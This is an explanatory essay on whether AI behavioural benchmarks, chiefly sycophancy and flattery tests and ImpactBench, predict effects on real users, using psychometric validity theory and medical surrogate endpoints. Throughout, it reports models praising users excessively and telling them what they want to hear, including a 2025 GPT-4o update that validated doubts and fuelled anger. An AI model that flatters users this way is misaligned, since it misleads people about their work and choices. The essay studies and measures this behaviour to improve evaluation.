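# Do AI behaviour benchmarks predict effects on real users?

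## What a benchmark score is taken to predict

A behavioural benchmark is a fixed procedure that collects responses from an AI model and scores its behaviour, such as how often it flatters people or whether it sounds more confident than it should. The score describes the model, but people choosing between models usually want to know how a model will affect its users, and they read the score as a forecast of that. Testing the forecast requires also measuring a *user outcome*, which is a change in a person who has used the model, for example in trust, belief, accuracy or loneliness.

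Suppose a college wants a chatbot to give students feedback on their work. In *Sycophantic Praise*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 praised users excessively in 12.0% of the replies they scored, and DeepSeek V4 Flash in 32.3%. The college buys Claude because it looks safer for students. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) note in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* that benchmark scores shape such decisions. Claude may be safer, but no students took part in the research, and Vennemeyer and colleagues list as a limitation that they did not measure how the praise affects anyone.

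### The parts of a behavioural benchmark

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, treats a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand for some phenomenon. In the mathematics benchmark GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step reasoning, the task is a set of school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. Behaviours such as flattery have no answer key, so a behavioural benchmark also needs a judge. It therefore has four parts: prompts, the model's responses, a judge and an aggregate score.

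In the flattery test, each prompt combines a persona with something that person says. For example, a five-year-old and an engineer might each solve an easy sum, or a therapist might offer a weak argument about the morality of being a doctor. The 13,200 combinations cover mathematics, chemistry, economics, moral reasoning and two kinds of profound-sounding nonsense. After the model under test replies, an *LLM judge* (a language model that labels or scores another model's responses) marks any praise in each sentence of the reply and rates its strength. The sum of these ratings is the observed praise, P.

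The researchers compare P with the praise the person deserved, W, which depends on the quality of the contribution (V) and on what such a person could be expected to manage (E), both on a scale from 0 to 1:

W = α · σ(β₀ + β₁(V − E))

excess praise = max(0, P − W)

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that stops deserved praise from growing without limit. The researchers set the constants α, β₀ and β₁ by fitting the formula to judgements that two of them made of sample replies. "Great job!" therefore counts as flattery when an engineer gets the sum right, but not when a five-year-old does. The benchmark makes this calculation separately for praise of the person, the effort and the result, then combines the three. The percentages that the college compared are the shares of replies whose excess is too high.

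Other benchmarks have the same four parts but fill them in differently. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tests *sycophancy*, the broader habit of telling users what they want to hear by agreeing, flattering or avoiding criticism. A *simulated user*, a language model playing the person in the conversation, writes the prompts. It argues its case over five messages and responds to what the tested model writes. The judge reads the whole transcript and grades it from 1 (a pass) to 4. The headline figure is the share of 390 scenarios graded 2 or worse, which ranged from 26.2% for Grok 4.6 to 64.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

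Safety benchmarks tend to focus on older concerns. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 of them and found that 170 test for risks defined in advance, such as toxic language, demographic bias or jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into breaking its own rules). Most reduce the result to a pass rate. Benchmarks of a model's character test whether it flatters or manipulates the user, encourages attachment or overstates its confidence. Whether scores predict effects on real users matters most for these benchmarks, because the concern is how the model affects the person in the conversation.

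### Kinds of validity

Psychologists faced the same problem with tests of people. In the early 1950s, an American Psychological Association committee worked out what a publisher should investigate before releasing a test. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) explained the terms that came out of this work.

*Criterion validity* is how well a score tracks an independently measured outcome that matters, which psychologists call the criterion. The investigator gives the test, measures the criterion and computes a correlation between the two. If the investigator measures the criterion after giving the test, the study concerns *predictive validity*, the kind that the college needs. In Cronbach and Meehl's example, an employer gives applicants a test with blocks only because the score may predict something about the work.

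The analogy with chatbots is imperfect because the college has a harder prediction to make than the employer. The employer uses the block-arranging test to predict how the applicant who took it will do the job, whereas the college has to use a chatbot's result on the flattery test to predict an effect on a student.

*Construct validity* is the degree to which a score supports claims about the quality it is said to measure. It matters when no single criterion defines that quality. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test that correlates at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. The test can be used to predict sweating without interpreting the correlation. Calling it a measure of proneness to anxiety requires more evidence, because it might be measuring academic ambition. A flattery score raises similar doubts. Praise adds up across the sentences of a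 reply, so a wordy model might score worse than a terse one with the same tendency to flatter.

The college also took "flatters less" to mean "safer". Results from Pulipaka and colleagues give a reason to be cautious about that inference. Besides sycophancy, they scored how often a model ignored, distorted or overrode what users shared about their feelings and choices. A buyer who chose the least sycophantic of the eight models would get Grok 4.6, which failed 26.4% of those scenarios, while none of the other seven failed more than 5.5%.

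*Convergent validity* is agreement between different tests meant to measure the same quality. Desai and colleagues tested for it by ranking 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of which concerned safety. Rankings from safety benchmarks with the same stated concept often agreed only weakly. This could be because some of the tests are poor or because their makers mean different things by the same word, and the weak correlation alone is not enough to determine which. Strong agreement would not settle the college's question either, since two flattery tests could rank every model identically without predicting anything about students.

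Testing bodies now call a score valid for a particular use, rather than calling a test valid in general. Three professional associations jointly publish the American norms in the *Standards for Educational & Psychological Testing* (2014). For example, the same flattery score could accurately describe how a model writes but poorly predict how students will judge their own essays.

### Correct labels and real effects

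Evidence that the judge labels responses correctly does not show that the labelled behaviour affects anyone, though it is easily mistaken for evidence of such an effect.

The flattery benchmark's metric agrees well with human labels. Given one reply that the researchers had marked as excessive and one that they had not, it ranks the pair correctly about 92% of the time (an AUROC of 0.919). Against the labels of two veteran schoolteachers untrained in the method, its AUROC is 0.843. A general-purpose LLM judge scored about 0.70 in both comparisons. These results make it likely that Claude Sonnet 4.6 flattered less than DeepSeek V4 Flash on these prompts, but they are not evidence that excess praise affects users. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), a study of common-sense tests, makes the same distinction, noting that cleaner annotation improves a dataset without establishing that its scores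 track outside results.

A benchmark can also predict an outcome without measuring what it is meant to measure. Suppose a judge kept mistaking warmth for flattery. Its scores would fail any check against human labels. But if warm chatbots lead students to overrate their essays, the scores would still predict that outcome fairly well, just as the block test can be useful to an employer who doesn't care about blocks.

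### From the score to the student

The college's inference passes through four steps:

1. **Score.** The model flatters less in the test.
2. **Ordinary use.** It also flatters less in the product, with real people typing.
3. **Exposure.** A given student therefore meets less flattery.
4. **Change.** Meeting less flattery leaves that student better off, for instance with a more accurate view of their own work.

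Any of the connections can break while the rest hold.

The model's context changes between the test and ordinary use. The college will probably add a system prompt (standing instructions from whoever runs the product), and the chatbot may remember facts about each student. When Pulipaka and colleagues instructed Gemini 3.8 Flash to put accuracy first, its sycophancy rate fell from 64.4% to 7.4%. Memory can have the opposite effect. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), adding a profile of the user raised sycophancy in all 14 models, by about 0.3 to 21 percentage points. Two chatbots with equal scores in a test without profiles could therefore differ by about 20 points once profiles are added. Sycophancy might still mislead students, but at rates the test did not predict. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) concludes that tests without such context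 may understate the behaviour.

A test can also miss behaviour it wasn't built to detect. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model, and began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the pre-launch tests of behaviour had "generally looked good". None of the tests in its release process specifically tracked sycophancy, so good results were weak evidence about whether the update was sycophantic.

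Even if the test matches ordinary use on average, an overall score can mislead a particular student. Claude Sonnet 4.6's overall rate of excess praise is 12.0%, but its rate is 0.3% in chemistry and 41.9% in moral reasoning. A chemistry student would hardly ever encounter the problem, whereas a philosophy student who chose Claude for its low score would encounter it at a higher rate than DeepSeek's overall 32.3%. DeepSeek's rate in moral reasoning is even higher, at 67.7%, so Claude still ranks better there, but the subject affects how much excess praise this student gets more than the choice of chatbot does.

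Failure rates are just as uneven in real conversations. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports that about 6% of sampled chats sought personal guidance and that an automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of those, or roughly one chat in 200 overall. Among the guidance chats, the rate was 25% when the topic was relationships and 38% when it was spirituality. It was 18% when the user pushed back and 9% when they did not. Yu and colleagues recommend multiplying a benchmark's failure rate by how common the relevant requests are in real use. By their estimate, Claude 3 Haiku, an older model that refused 97.8% of self-harm prompts and 95.1% of hateful ones, would let through about 1 self-harm request and 7 hateful requests in every 100,000 queries. This method estimates exposure for a typical query, but a particular student's exposure depends on what that student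 asks.

The connection between exposure and change has been studied least, and intuition has predicted it poorly. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, asked 1,500 people which way they were leaning on decisions such as how to invest or how much to give away, let some of them discuss the choice with a chatbot, and recorded their final choices. The chatbot was clearly sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument favoured the user's leaning, and it was more flattering than critical in all 30 tasks. Human raters broadly confirmed the LLM labels behind these figures. Conlon and Schwardmann also surveyed 249 researchers, 82.3% of whom expected the advice to push people with opposite leanings further apart. Instead, it brought their choices closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations compared with people who had no chat.

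This is probably because the chatbot gave users information as well as flattery. On tasks with a right answer, people who used the chatbot became more accurate, and choices converged more in conversations where it stated more facts. So even though the benchmark correctly identified sycophancy and users encountered it, a high score did not mean they would have been better off without the chatbot.

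The college has a slightly different question, which of two chatbots to choose, and the experiment gives some support for using the flattery score to answer it. A version prompted to be even more sycophantic drew people together less, though it still did not drive them apart compared with no chat. But Conlon and Schwardmann changed the sycophancy while keeping the underlying model the same, whereas Claude and DeepSeek differ in many other ways that a flattery score doesn't measure, including how much correct information they give a student.

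## What benchmark makers usually check instead

Benchmark makers usually offer evidence that is easier to collect than measurements of users, such as people's agreement with the judge's labels, and many offer less than that.

### How often makers examine validity

Bean and colleagues started their review with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and a language model screened out most of those. Then 29 experts reviewed the remaining papers, kept 445 that introduced a benchmark, and recorded what each benchmark's makers had done to support it.

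Of the 445 papers, 53.4% presented some evidence of construct validity. This standard was easy to meet, since it counted makers who only suggested that their design captured users' intentions better. Fewer, 31.2%, compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting. This comes closest to what the college needs, because it bears on whether the model behaves the same way outside the test, but a benchmark can pass such a comparison without anyone measuring users. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so readers of the other papers had no statistical basis for judging whether a gap between two models was due to chance.

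Another 35.2% compared their benchmark with others on a similar subject. Desai and colleagues point out that this check is weak because few if any of the other benchmarks have been validated either. Their example is BBQ, a test of social bias. Models' rankings on its accuracy score are closer to their rankings on reasoning tests than to their rankings on other bias tests, so it may be measuring reasoning. BBQ is often the only bias benchmark that companies report when they release a model.

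Bean and colleagues' percentages are approximate. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged a kappa of 0.524, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review. Only 8.1% of the benchmarks it covers concerned alignment, the category closest to flattery or manipulation.

Yu and colleagues coded 210 safety benchmarks. New patterns stopped appearing at about 160, and they continued to make sure. They call their counts indicative rather than precise. In their sample, 81% of benchmarks focused on predefined risks, and 79% used a pass/fail rate as their main or only result. In a pass rate, a slightly careless reply and a dangerous one count as the same failure. Only 36 benchmarks distinguished levels of severity, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for the levels. Most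 (68%) tested only a single exchange, although people often talk to chatbots at length.

Yu and colleagues describe the typical safety score as a proxy of a proxy, because a set of prompts stands in for the harm and the score stands in for how the model handled those prompts. Halving a toxicity score therefore does not necessarily halve the harm to users.

Yu and colleagues built a small benchmark to show how makers could do better, but even its careful scoring does not measure outcomes. It covers American teenagers' conversations about mental health, and it weights failures by severity and by how many teenagers probably have such conversations. In scenarios about suicide attempts, the estimated burden of potential harm is about 14 times higher for GPT-5.6 Sol than for Claude Sonnet 5, although each model's replies fell below the "good" threshold 12.5% of the time. Most of the difference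 comes from ChatGPT's larger estimated share of users (59%, against 3% for Claude). The burden estimate could help a regulator decide where to look first, but it would mislead a parent choosing between the two models. Yu and colleagues say that it does not estimate how many people were harmed or any clinical outcome.

Many makers do not even check the judge. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3,334 papers on text generation. The share using an LLM judge rose from less than 1% before 2023 to 46% in 2025, while the share using human evaluation fell from 51% in 2020 to 43% in 2025. Only 16% of the 2025 papers, roughly a third of those that used an LLM judge, reported comparing its ratings with people's. Where researchers made the comparison, judges tracked people's ratings of overall quality but matched them much less well on specific criteria such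 as fluency. That is worrying for behavioural benchmarks, which ask judges about very specific things.

### ImpactBench, from metric to grade

ImpactBench is a useful case because its makers checked much more than most benchmark makers do. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) present it as a response to the need for tools that let developers "anticipate how AI systems will affect individuals before those effects occur".

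The benchmark has 809 metrics, each describing one observable behaviour labelled as desirable (460 metrics) or harmful (349). Claude Opus 5 drafted the metrics from experts' submissions and existing benchmarks, and researchers then reviewed them. For each metric, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote three situations, each with a teenage and an adult version.

In one of the researchers' examples, a learner torn between a design course and a programming course asks the chatbot to choose. The desirable behaviour is to invite the learner to think it through. Claude Sonnet 5 plays the learner for up to six turns, with private instructions to make the tested model fail. The scenario also fixes some of the learner's moves in advance, called anchors, such as bringing up an enrolment deadline on the third turn. The anchors put every model under the same pressure, and the learner can otherwise respond freely.

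GPT-5.6 Luna then judges whether the behaviour occurred, given the conversation and the definition of the metric. In the example, it checks whether the chatbot invited the user to weigh the options, and a comparison written by the chatbot alone would not be enough. A model passes when it shows a desirable behaviour or avoids a harmful one.

Across 48,540 conversations, ten models showed the desirable behaviour 68.7% of the time and avoided the harmful one 53.1% of the time. They did worst on learning and skill development, at 45.9% and 16.3%.

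The public website turns these pass rates into an "AI Nutrition Label" with letter grades. Under "Promotes Learning & Skill Development", GPT-5.6 Luna gets an F and Claude Sonnet 5 gets a D−. MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* lists educators considering a tutoring product among the people who can use the label. The college from the previous section is in that position and could easily take the F as a forecast of how much its students would learn.

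### What the checks establish

The researchers tested most parts of this pipeline:

| Check | Result | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Ten internal experts rated scenarios for 10.5% of the metrics | 75.9% of ratings were good or very good | Most scenarios give the behaviour a fair chance to appear |
| Internal experts rated the simulated users in 86 conversations | 81.4% seemed somewhat or very realistic | The conversations look plausible to experts |
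| Researchers repeated conversations with and without anchors | Repeats disagreed on which planned points came up 6.1% of the time with anchors, 18.9% without | Anchors make the test more uniform |
| Luna judged 240 conversations three times | All three verdicts matched in 82.5% of cases (kappa 0.731) | The judge is fairly consistent |
| Internal experts reviewed 87 verdicts | They agreed with 80.5%, disagreed with 6.9% and were unsure about the rest | The verdicts usually look right to the project's own experts |
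| Outside experts labelled conversations themselves | The majority matched the judge in 83.3% of cases (kappa 0.667) | The labels usually match those of independent experts |
| Researchers resampled the metrics 10,000 times | GPT-5.6 Terra's lead over Luna was clear for harmful behaviours but not for desirable ones | Some gaps between models depend on which metrics the suite includes |

These checks give good reason to take the scores seriously as descriptions of how the models behaved in the test, but none of them measured a change in a user. Even the realism ratings are experts' impressions of simulated people, and they don't establish how well the simulations match real users.

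The comparison with outside experts is the strongest evidence about the labels. Kappa corrects raw agreement for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The judge agreed with the experts 83.3% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. This gives a kappa of 0.667, meaning agreement was two-thirds of the way from chance to perfect, which is respectable for labels this subjective. But the 19 experts covered only 18 of the 809 metrics, and 126 of the 162 conversations they read had only one reviewer.

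The small sample also makes favouritism hard to detect. Luna was the judge and one of the ten models tested. It had the second-highest pass rate on both kinds of metric, behind Terra, which belongs to the same family. These rankings may be fair, but running the same judge three times could not reveal a consistent preference for its own family's style.

The experts did not always agree with each other either. For four of the metrics, four or five experts labelled the same nine conversations. The researchers measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but handles more than two raters. Alpha was 0.538 for whether the chatbot suggested breaks or limits, but only 0.121, close to chance, for whether it guided a learner towards an answer instead of supplying one. The exact values are uncertain because nine conversations per metric is very few and these came from an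 earlier set of models.

Reviewers' comments suggest that the disagreement arose partly because the definition did not clearly separate supporting a learner's reasoning from listing the steps to follow. When experts are this divided, matching their majority does not show that the judge is right. Measuring how well students later solve similar problems by themselves could help settle the matter. If students who received a list of steps did just as well, a definition that failed the chatbot for listing steps would be too strict for the college's purposes.

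ImpactBench's makers had reasons for the behaviours they chose. Contributors have to justify each submission with evidence, and the learning metrics draw on research in which unguided use of AI weakened learning, while systems that prompted people to reason strengthened their judgement. This research is a reason to mark a chatbot down for handing over a finished essay, but it doesn't show that a model with a higher pass rate leaves students knowing more. The earlier studies tested particular systems on particular tasks, and students can ignore a chatbot's prompts to reason.

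Archiwaranguprok and colleagues call their metrics "behavioral proxies for human impact, not downstream outcomes themselves", and add that passing a metric on supporting agency does not show that users become more autonomous. They regard linking the scores to real outcomes as the essential next step. They also warn that the conversations are stress tests, so the failure rates do not estimate how often a behaviour occurs in ordinary use. Luna's F therefore grades its behaviour under pressure from a simulated user, although the word "promotes" on the label suggests an effect on real users.

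### When the judge doesn't know the user

A judge and a human expert can also agree because they are missing the same information. If a user has an eating disorder but never mentions it, both may read the transcript and call a diet plan safe.

In *Safe for Whom?* (2026), Kempermann, Macharla Vasu and colleagues examined how much this information matters. They asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro common questions about health and money. People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice wrote profiles of imaginary clients with low, medium or high vulnerability. OpenAI's o3 model then rated each reply's safety from 1 to 7, once for a generic user and once for a user with a given profile.

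In one of their examples, a user asks a chatbot how to get in shape for a big event, and it recommends a moderate calorie deficit and regular exercise. This is sensible advice for a healthy 27-year-old runner, but it could be dangerous for a 17-year-old who has just finished treatment for anorexia.

When the judge saw the user's full profile, the average rating for highly vulnerable users fell from about 5 ("safe") to about 3 ("somewhat unsafe"). The drop appeared for all three models and in both subjects. Ratings for users with low vulnerability rose slightly. In a second experiment, the researchers added up to five personal facts to the question so that the chatbot could adapt its advice. Ratings for highly vulnerable users rose to almost 4, but the judge's ratings with and without the full profile still differed by about one point.

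In the first experiment, the judge rated identical replies under both conditions, so the fall from 5 to 3 came entirely from the information the judge was given. ImpactBench's judge is given the transcript but not the description of the user, so a fact that never comes up in the conversation can't affect the verdict, however important it would be to a real person.

The professionals wrote the profiles, but a language model did the rating, so the result is not evidence that vulnerable users came to harm, or even expert opinion that they would. Kempermann and colleagues did not validate the model's ratings against expert judgement, which they describe as a fundamental limitation. Some drop was also to be expected, because the instructions for the high-vulnerability profiles asked for several compounding risks.

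If a panel of clinicians had given the same ratings, their view would deserve more weight than o3's, and given the stakes, it might be enough reason to change how the chatbot answers. But it would still be a prediction. Whether the 17-year-old is harmed depends on whether she follows the advice, what she would have done without it and whether anyone around her notices, and clinicians can only make an informed guess about these from a transcript and a profile. To measure the advice's effect, researchers would have to find out what users did after receiving it and compare them with similar users who received different advice or none.

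## How to test a score against user outcomes

Researchers can test whether a benchmark predicts user outcomes by comparing models, altered versions of one model, conversations or individual test items. In the table, a *steered condition* is a version of a model that researchers have altered, by a prompt or an internal adjustment, to show more or less of one behaviour.

| What researchers compare | What the design can show | Main weakness |
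|---|---|---|
| Many models | Whether models with different scores affect users differently | User studies can rarely afford many models |
| Steered conditions of one model | Whether changing the behaviour changes the outcome | The conditions may be more extreme than any real product |
| Conversations, often with one model | Whether the behaviour and the outcome occur together in ordinary use | Users influence both |
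| Test items | Where the test misjudges what users achieve | Hundreds of items may still cover only one model |

### Comparing many models

The college from the first section wants to know which chatbot to buy, so the most direct test is to compare chatbots. Researchers could randomly assign students to ten chatbots and later measure how much the students in each group overrate their own essays. They would then correlate the group averages with the chatbots' flattery scores to get the *validity coefficient*. Without random assignment, students who like praise might pick the chatbots that praise them.

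Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose a version of this design for dangerous uses of AI. Their outcome is uplift (U), the ratio of people's performance on a harmful task with a model to their performance without it. They suggest predicting it from several benchmark scores (BM):

U ~ β₁BM₁ + β₂BM₂ + … + βₙBMₙ

Developers could then forecast a new model's uplift without a human trial, and run trials only for spot checks and worrying forecasts. But data is scarce, and none of the published evaluations that Vaccaro and colleagues tabulate gives this ratio for more than three models. A regression with as many coefficients as models can fit the past results perfectly even if the benchmarks have no predictive value.

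Researchers who compare tests with other tests can include far more models than those who run user studies, because adding a model takes only more computation, while a user study needs another group of people for each one. Desai and colleagues included 53 models in their comparison of tests.

Suppose the college's study of ten chatbots finds a correlation of 0.6. The usual way to calculate the uncertainty is the Fisher transformation, which converts r to a scale on which its sampling error is roughly normal:

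z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)) = ½ ln(1.6 / 0.4) = 0.693

standard error = 1 / √(n − 3) = 1 / √7 = 0.378

95% interval for z = 0.693 ± 1.96 × 0.378 = −0.048 to 1.434

Converting the ends back to correlations gives an interval of about −0.05 to 0.89, so the flattery score might be nearly useless or an excellent guide. With 50 chatbots, the same correlation would have an interval of 0.39 to 0.75. Recruiting more students per chatbot makes each group's average more accurate, but the correlation is still based on only ten chatbots. The formula also treats the chatbots as independent, so the interval is probably too narrow when several come from the same company.

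Published comparisons have the same problem. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.60 between an LLM judge's scores and people's scores across five models, with a p-value of 0.28. *The Metacognitive Probe* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.643 between a new test and the knowledge benchmark MMLU, but with only eight models, this was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Neither correlation involved user outcomes, but a study comparing scores with user outcomes across so few models would be just as uncertain.

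A strong correlation could also come mostly from model size rather than flattery. Kearns (2025) found in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that model size predicts benchmark results so well that statistical methods meant to identify underlying abilities often pick up size instead. If larger models flatter less and also explain essay-writing better, their students will judge essays more accurately even if flattery has no effect. The college could still use the score as long as that pattern lasted, but the score would overestimate how accurately students judge essays after using a small model trained specifically not to flatter.

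### Noise and narrow ranges

Noise in either measure makes a validity coefficient look smaller than it is. A measure's *reliability* is the share of its variation that reflects real differences. A flattery score loses reliability if the judge changes its verdicts or the prompts are few, and a user outcome loses it if each chatbot has only a handful of students. The effect on the correlation is:

r_observed = r_true × √(rel_x × rel_y)

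If the true correlation is 0.6 and the two measures have reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.7, researchers should expect to observe a correlation of 0.6 × √(0.8 × 0.7), or about 0.45. With ten chatbots, the 95% interval around 0.45 runs from about −0.25 to 0.84, so a study this small could easily miss a useful relationship.

Researchers who know the reliabilities of both measures can undo the shrinkage by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the reliabilities' product, but this doesn't recover the lost precision. In *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, a Spotify study of when a test can replace a trial with users, Schultzberg (2026) simulated this with 200 product changes. The true squared correlation was 0.5, and half the variation in each measure was noise. Uncorrected estimates of the squared correlation were too low by 0.37 on average. Correction removed nearly all of this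 bias, but a typical estimate was still off by about 0.17.

The correction also assumes that the judge's error rates are the same for both versions of a chatbot. In Schultzberg's example, a judge recognises 90% of good replies and 95% of bad ones, and a new version raises the true share of good replies by 2 percentage points, to 65%. If the judge is 3 points worse at recognising good replies from the new version, the measured share falls by 0.25 points. Adding prompts reduces the uncertainty around that figure but doesn't correct the error. A judge that gives higher scores to the style of its own model family could produce this kind of error.

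A different problem, *restriction of range*, arises when all the tested models score alike. If every chatbot on the college's shortlist flatters in 10% to 14% of replies, these small differences can't account for much of the variation between students. Where the relationship is a straight line with even scatter, the correlation in the narrower group is:

r_narrow = r × u / √(1 + r²(u² − 1))

Here u is the spread (standard deviation) of scores in the narrower group divided by the spread in the full group. If the narrower group has half the spread, a correlation of 0.6 falls to 0.35. The score may therefore be good for ruling out a chatbot that flatters in 60% of replies but poor for choosing among finalists with similar scores.

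Widening the range raises the correlation. If adding some deliberately flattering chatbots doubles the spread of scores, a correlation of 0.6 rises to 0.83 under the same formula. A validity coefficient is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which models were included.

### Changing one behaviour

Different models may vary in too many ways to isolate the effect of one behaviour, so researchers can use steered conditions, in which they alter one model, randomly assign people to the versions and compare outcomes. Conlon and Schwardmann did this by prompting a chatbot to be more sycophantic than usual. With random assignment, a difference beyond chance comes from the alteration, but not necessarily from the intended behaviour. A prompt that reduces flattery, for example, might also make replies shorter or more accurate.

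Researchers often make the versions very different to get a clear result. Suppose one version flatters in 5% of replies and another in 90%, and students with the more flattering version overestimate their grades by 8 points more. That would show that flattery can matter, but DeepSeek's flattery rate is only about 20 percentage points higher than Claude's. If the effect is proportional, that difference would add about 1.9 points to students' overestimates. DeepSeek could more than offset this by explaining the marking criteria better, and the flattery score would then rank the two products in the wrong order. If flattery does harm only when it is constant, the difference might have no effect.

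An experiment with two conditions cannot reveal the shape of the relationship between score and outcome, because a straight line fits any two points. Adding versions with intermediate scores would help, but adding some real products would help more, because researchers could then check whether the effects of steering predict the differences between products.

### Comparing conversations

A researcher with access to a company's real conversations can have a judge score the chatbot's behaviour in each one, survey the users, and correlate the scores with the survey answers. This avoids artificial prompts and gives thousands of data points, but users influence both the chatbot's behaviour and their own outcomes. In Anthropic's data on personal guidance, for example, sycophancy was twice as common when users pushed back. Those users may have been surer of themselves from the start, which could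 also affect their survey answers.

Suppose 1,000 confident students and 1,000 unsure ones use a chatbot that flatters 40% of the confident students and 10% of the unsure ones. Flattery has no effect: 60% of confident students and 20% of unsure ones overrate their essays regardless. The totals are:

| | Students | Overrate their essays |
|---|---|---|
| Flattered | 500 | 260 (52%) |
| Not flattered | 1,500 | 540 (36%) |

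The 16-point difference comes entirely from who the students were. Comparing confident students only with other confident students would remove it, but researchers can do this only for traits they have measured. Confounding can also hide a real benefit. If a chatbot is warmest towards people in distress, warmth may appear alongside poor well-being even if the warmth helps them.

Even without confounding, a correlation across conversations may not show which chatbot is better. *A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make* (2003), a paper about clinical trials, demonstrates the problem geometrically. Suppose each unit of flattery adds exactly one point of overconfidence for chatbot A's users and two for chatbot B's. The correlation is perfect within each group. If A's users meet 10 units on average and B's meet 8, B has the better flattery score, but its users gain 16 points of overconfidence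 while A's gain 10. This could happen if B flatters less often but does so when people are making important decisions.

### Comparing item by item

Researchers can also give people the benchmark's questions. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend three conditions: people alone, the model alone, and people using the model. Suppose people score 50% alone, the model scores 90% alone, and people using the model score 60%. Uplift is the score with the model divided by people's score alone, 60/50 or 1.2, so the model helps. Dividing by the better solo score gives 60/90, or 0.67, so people using the model do much worse than the model alone.

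Comparing results on individual questions can show where the model answers correctly but its users don't. The test also needs a group working without the model, because an easy question raises both the model's score and its users' results, even if the users ignore the model.

This method works best for questions with right answers. For flattery, researchers could put real people in the benchmark's situations and check whether the ones where the chatbot gives the most praise also inflate people's opinion of their work the most. That could improve the test, but results from 500 situations with one chatbot would still be evidence only about that chatbot.

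### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Medical researchers often replace the outcome they care about with something quicker to measure, such as blood pressure instead of strokes. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* (Manyara, Davies and colleagues, 2024) defines such a *surrogate endpoint* as a substitute that researchers expect to predict a treatment's effect on how patients feel, function or survive. A flattery score is a similar substitute when the college uses it instead of measuring student outcomes.

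A surrogate can improve while patients get worse. In a trial of 15,067 people at high risk of heart disease, all taking a statin, the drug torcetrapib raised HDL ("good") cholesterol by 72% and lowered LDL ("bad") cholesterol by 25% within a year. The investigators stopped the trial early because the death rate was 58% higher with torcetrapib. They could not establish why, although the drug also raised blood pressure. A chatbot could likewise flatter less and still leave users worse off because of something the benchmark doesn't score.

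Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, set a strict standard: a test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. The main conditions, in simplified form, are:

P(outcome | surrogate, treatment) = P(outcome | surrogate)

P(outcome | surrogate) ≠ P(outcome)

The equality means that once researchers know a patient's surrogate value, knowing the treatment doesn't help them predict the outcome. The inequality means that the surrogate carries some information about the outcome. Prentice also had to exclude cases in which a treatment's effects on the surrogate cancel out and leave average risk unchanged.

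For chatbots, the equality would require students who received the same amount of flattery to do equally well whichever product they used. That is hard to believe of Claude and DeepSeek, because they also give different information. It is more plausible for two versions of one chatbot with slightly different instructions. Prentice similarly argued that blood pressure might be a suitable surrogate outcome for comparing drugs that lower it, but probably not for comparing drugs that lower cholesterol.

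Researchers now more commonly look for a *trial-level association*, which means collecting many trials and checking whether treatments with larger effects on the surrogate also have larger effects on the outcome. Blood pressure is a good surrogate by this test. Manyara and colleagues cite an analysis of 123 drug trials, with 613,815 participants, in which larger reductions in blood pressure went with proportionally larger reductions in cardiovascular events. Many other surrogates are weaker. In a review of cancer trials, 52% of surrogates had a correlation of 0.7 or less with the effect on overall survival, and only 23% reached 0.85.

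### Which parts carry over

The trial-level approach suits benchmarks because it doesn't require researchers to measure the score and the user outcome in the same person, and a benchmark has no real users. Each "trial" compares two models, or two versions of one, and contributes a difference in score and a difference in user outcome. To check Prentice's conditions instead, researchers would have to score the conversations that participants had, which would reintroduce confounding. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* notes that the conditions ignore common causes of the surrogate and the outcome. Here, a student's confidence could be one such cause.

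Manyara and colleagues want evidence of an association both across patients and across trials. Schultzberg proves that Prentice's conditions can hold in every trial even though effects on the score do not predict effects on users, and that effects on the score can predict effects on users even when the conditions fail. For someone choosing between products, the association across trials matters more.

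A score must predict user outcomes strongly to replace user studies. Schultzberg gives a hypothetical example of a customer-support chatbot whose test explains 60% of the variation in true effects on users. A company willing to accept a 10% risk of error could release a change if the score rose by at least 2.94 percentage points and reject it if the score fell by at least 3.02. About 80% of changes would fall in between and still need a trial with users.

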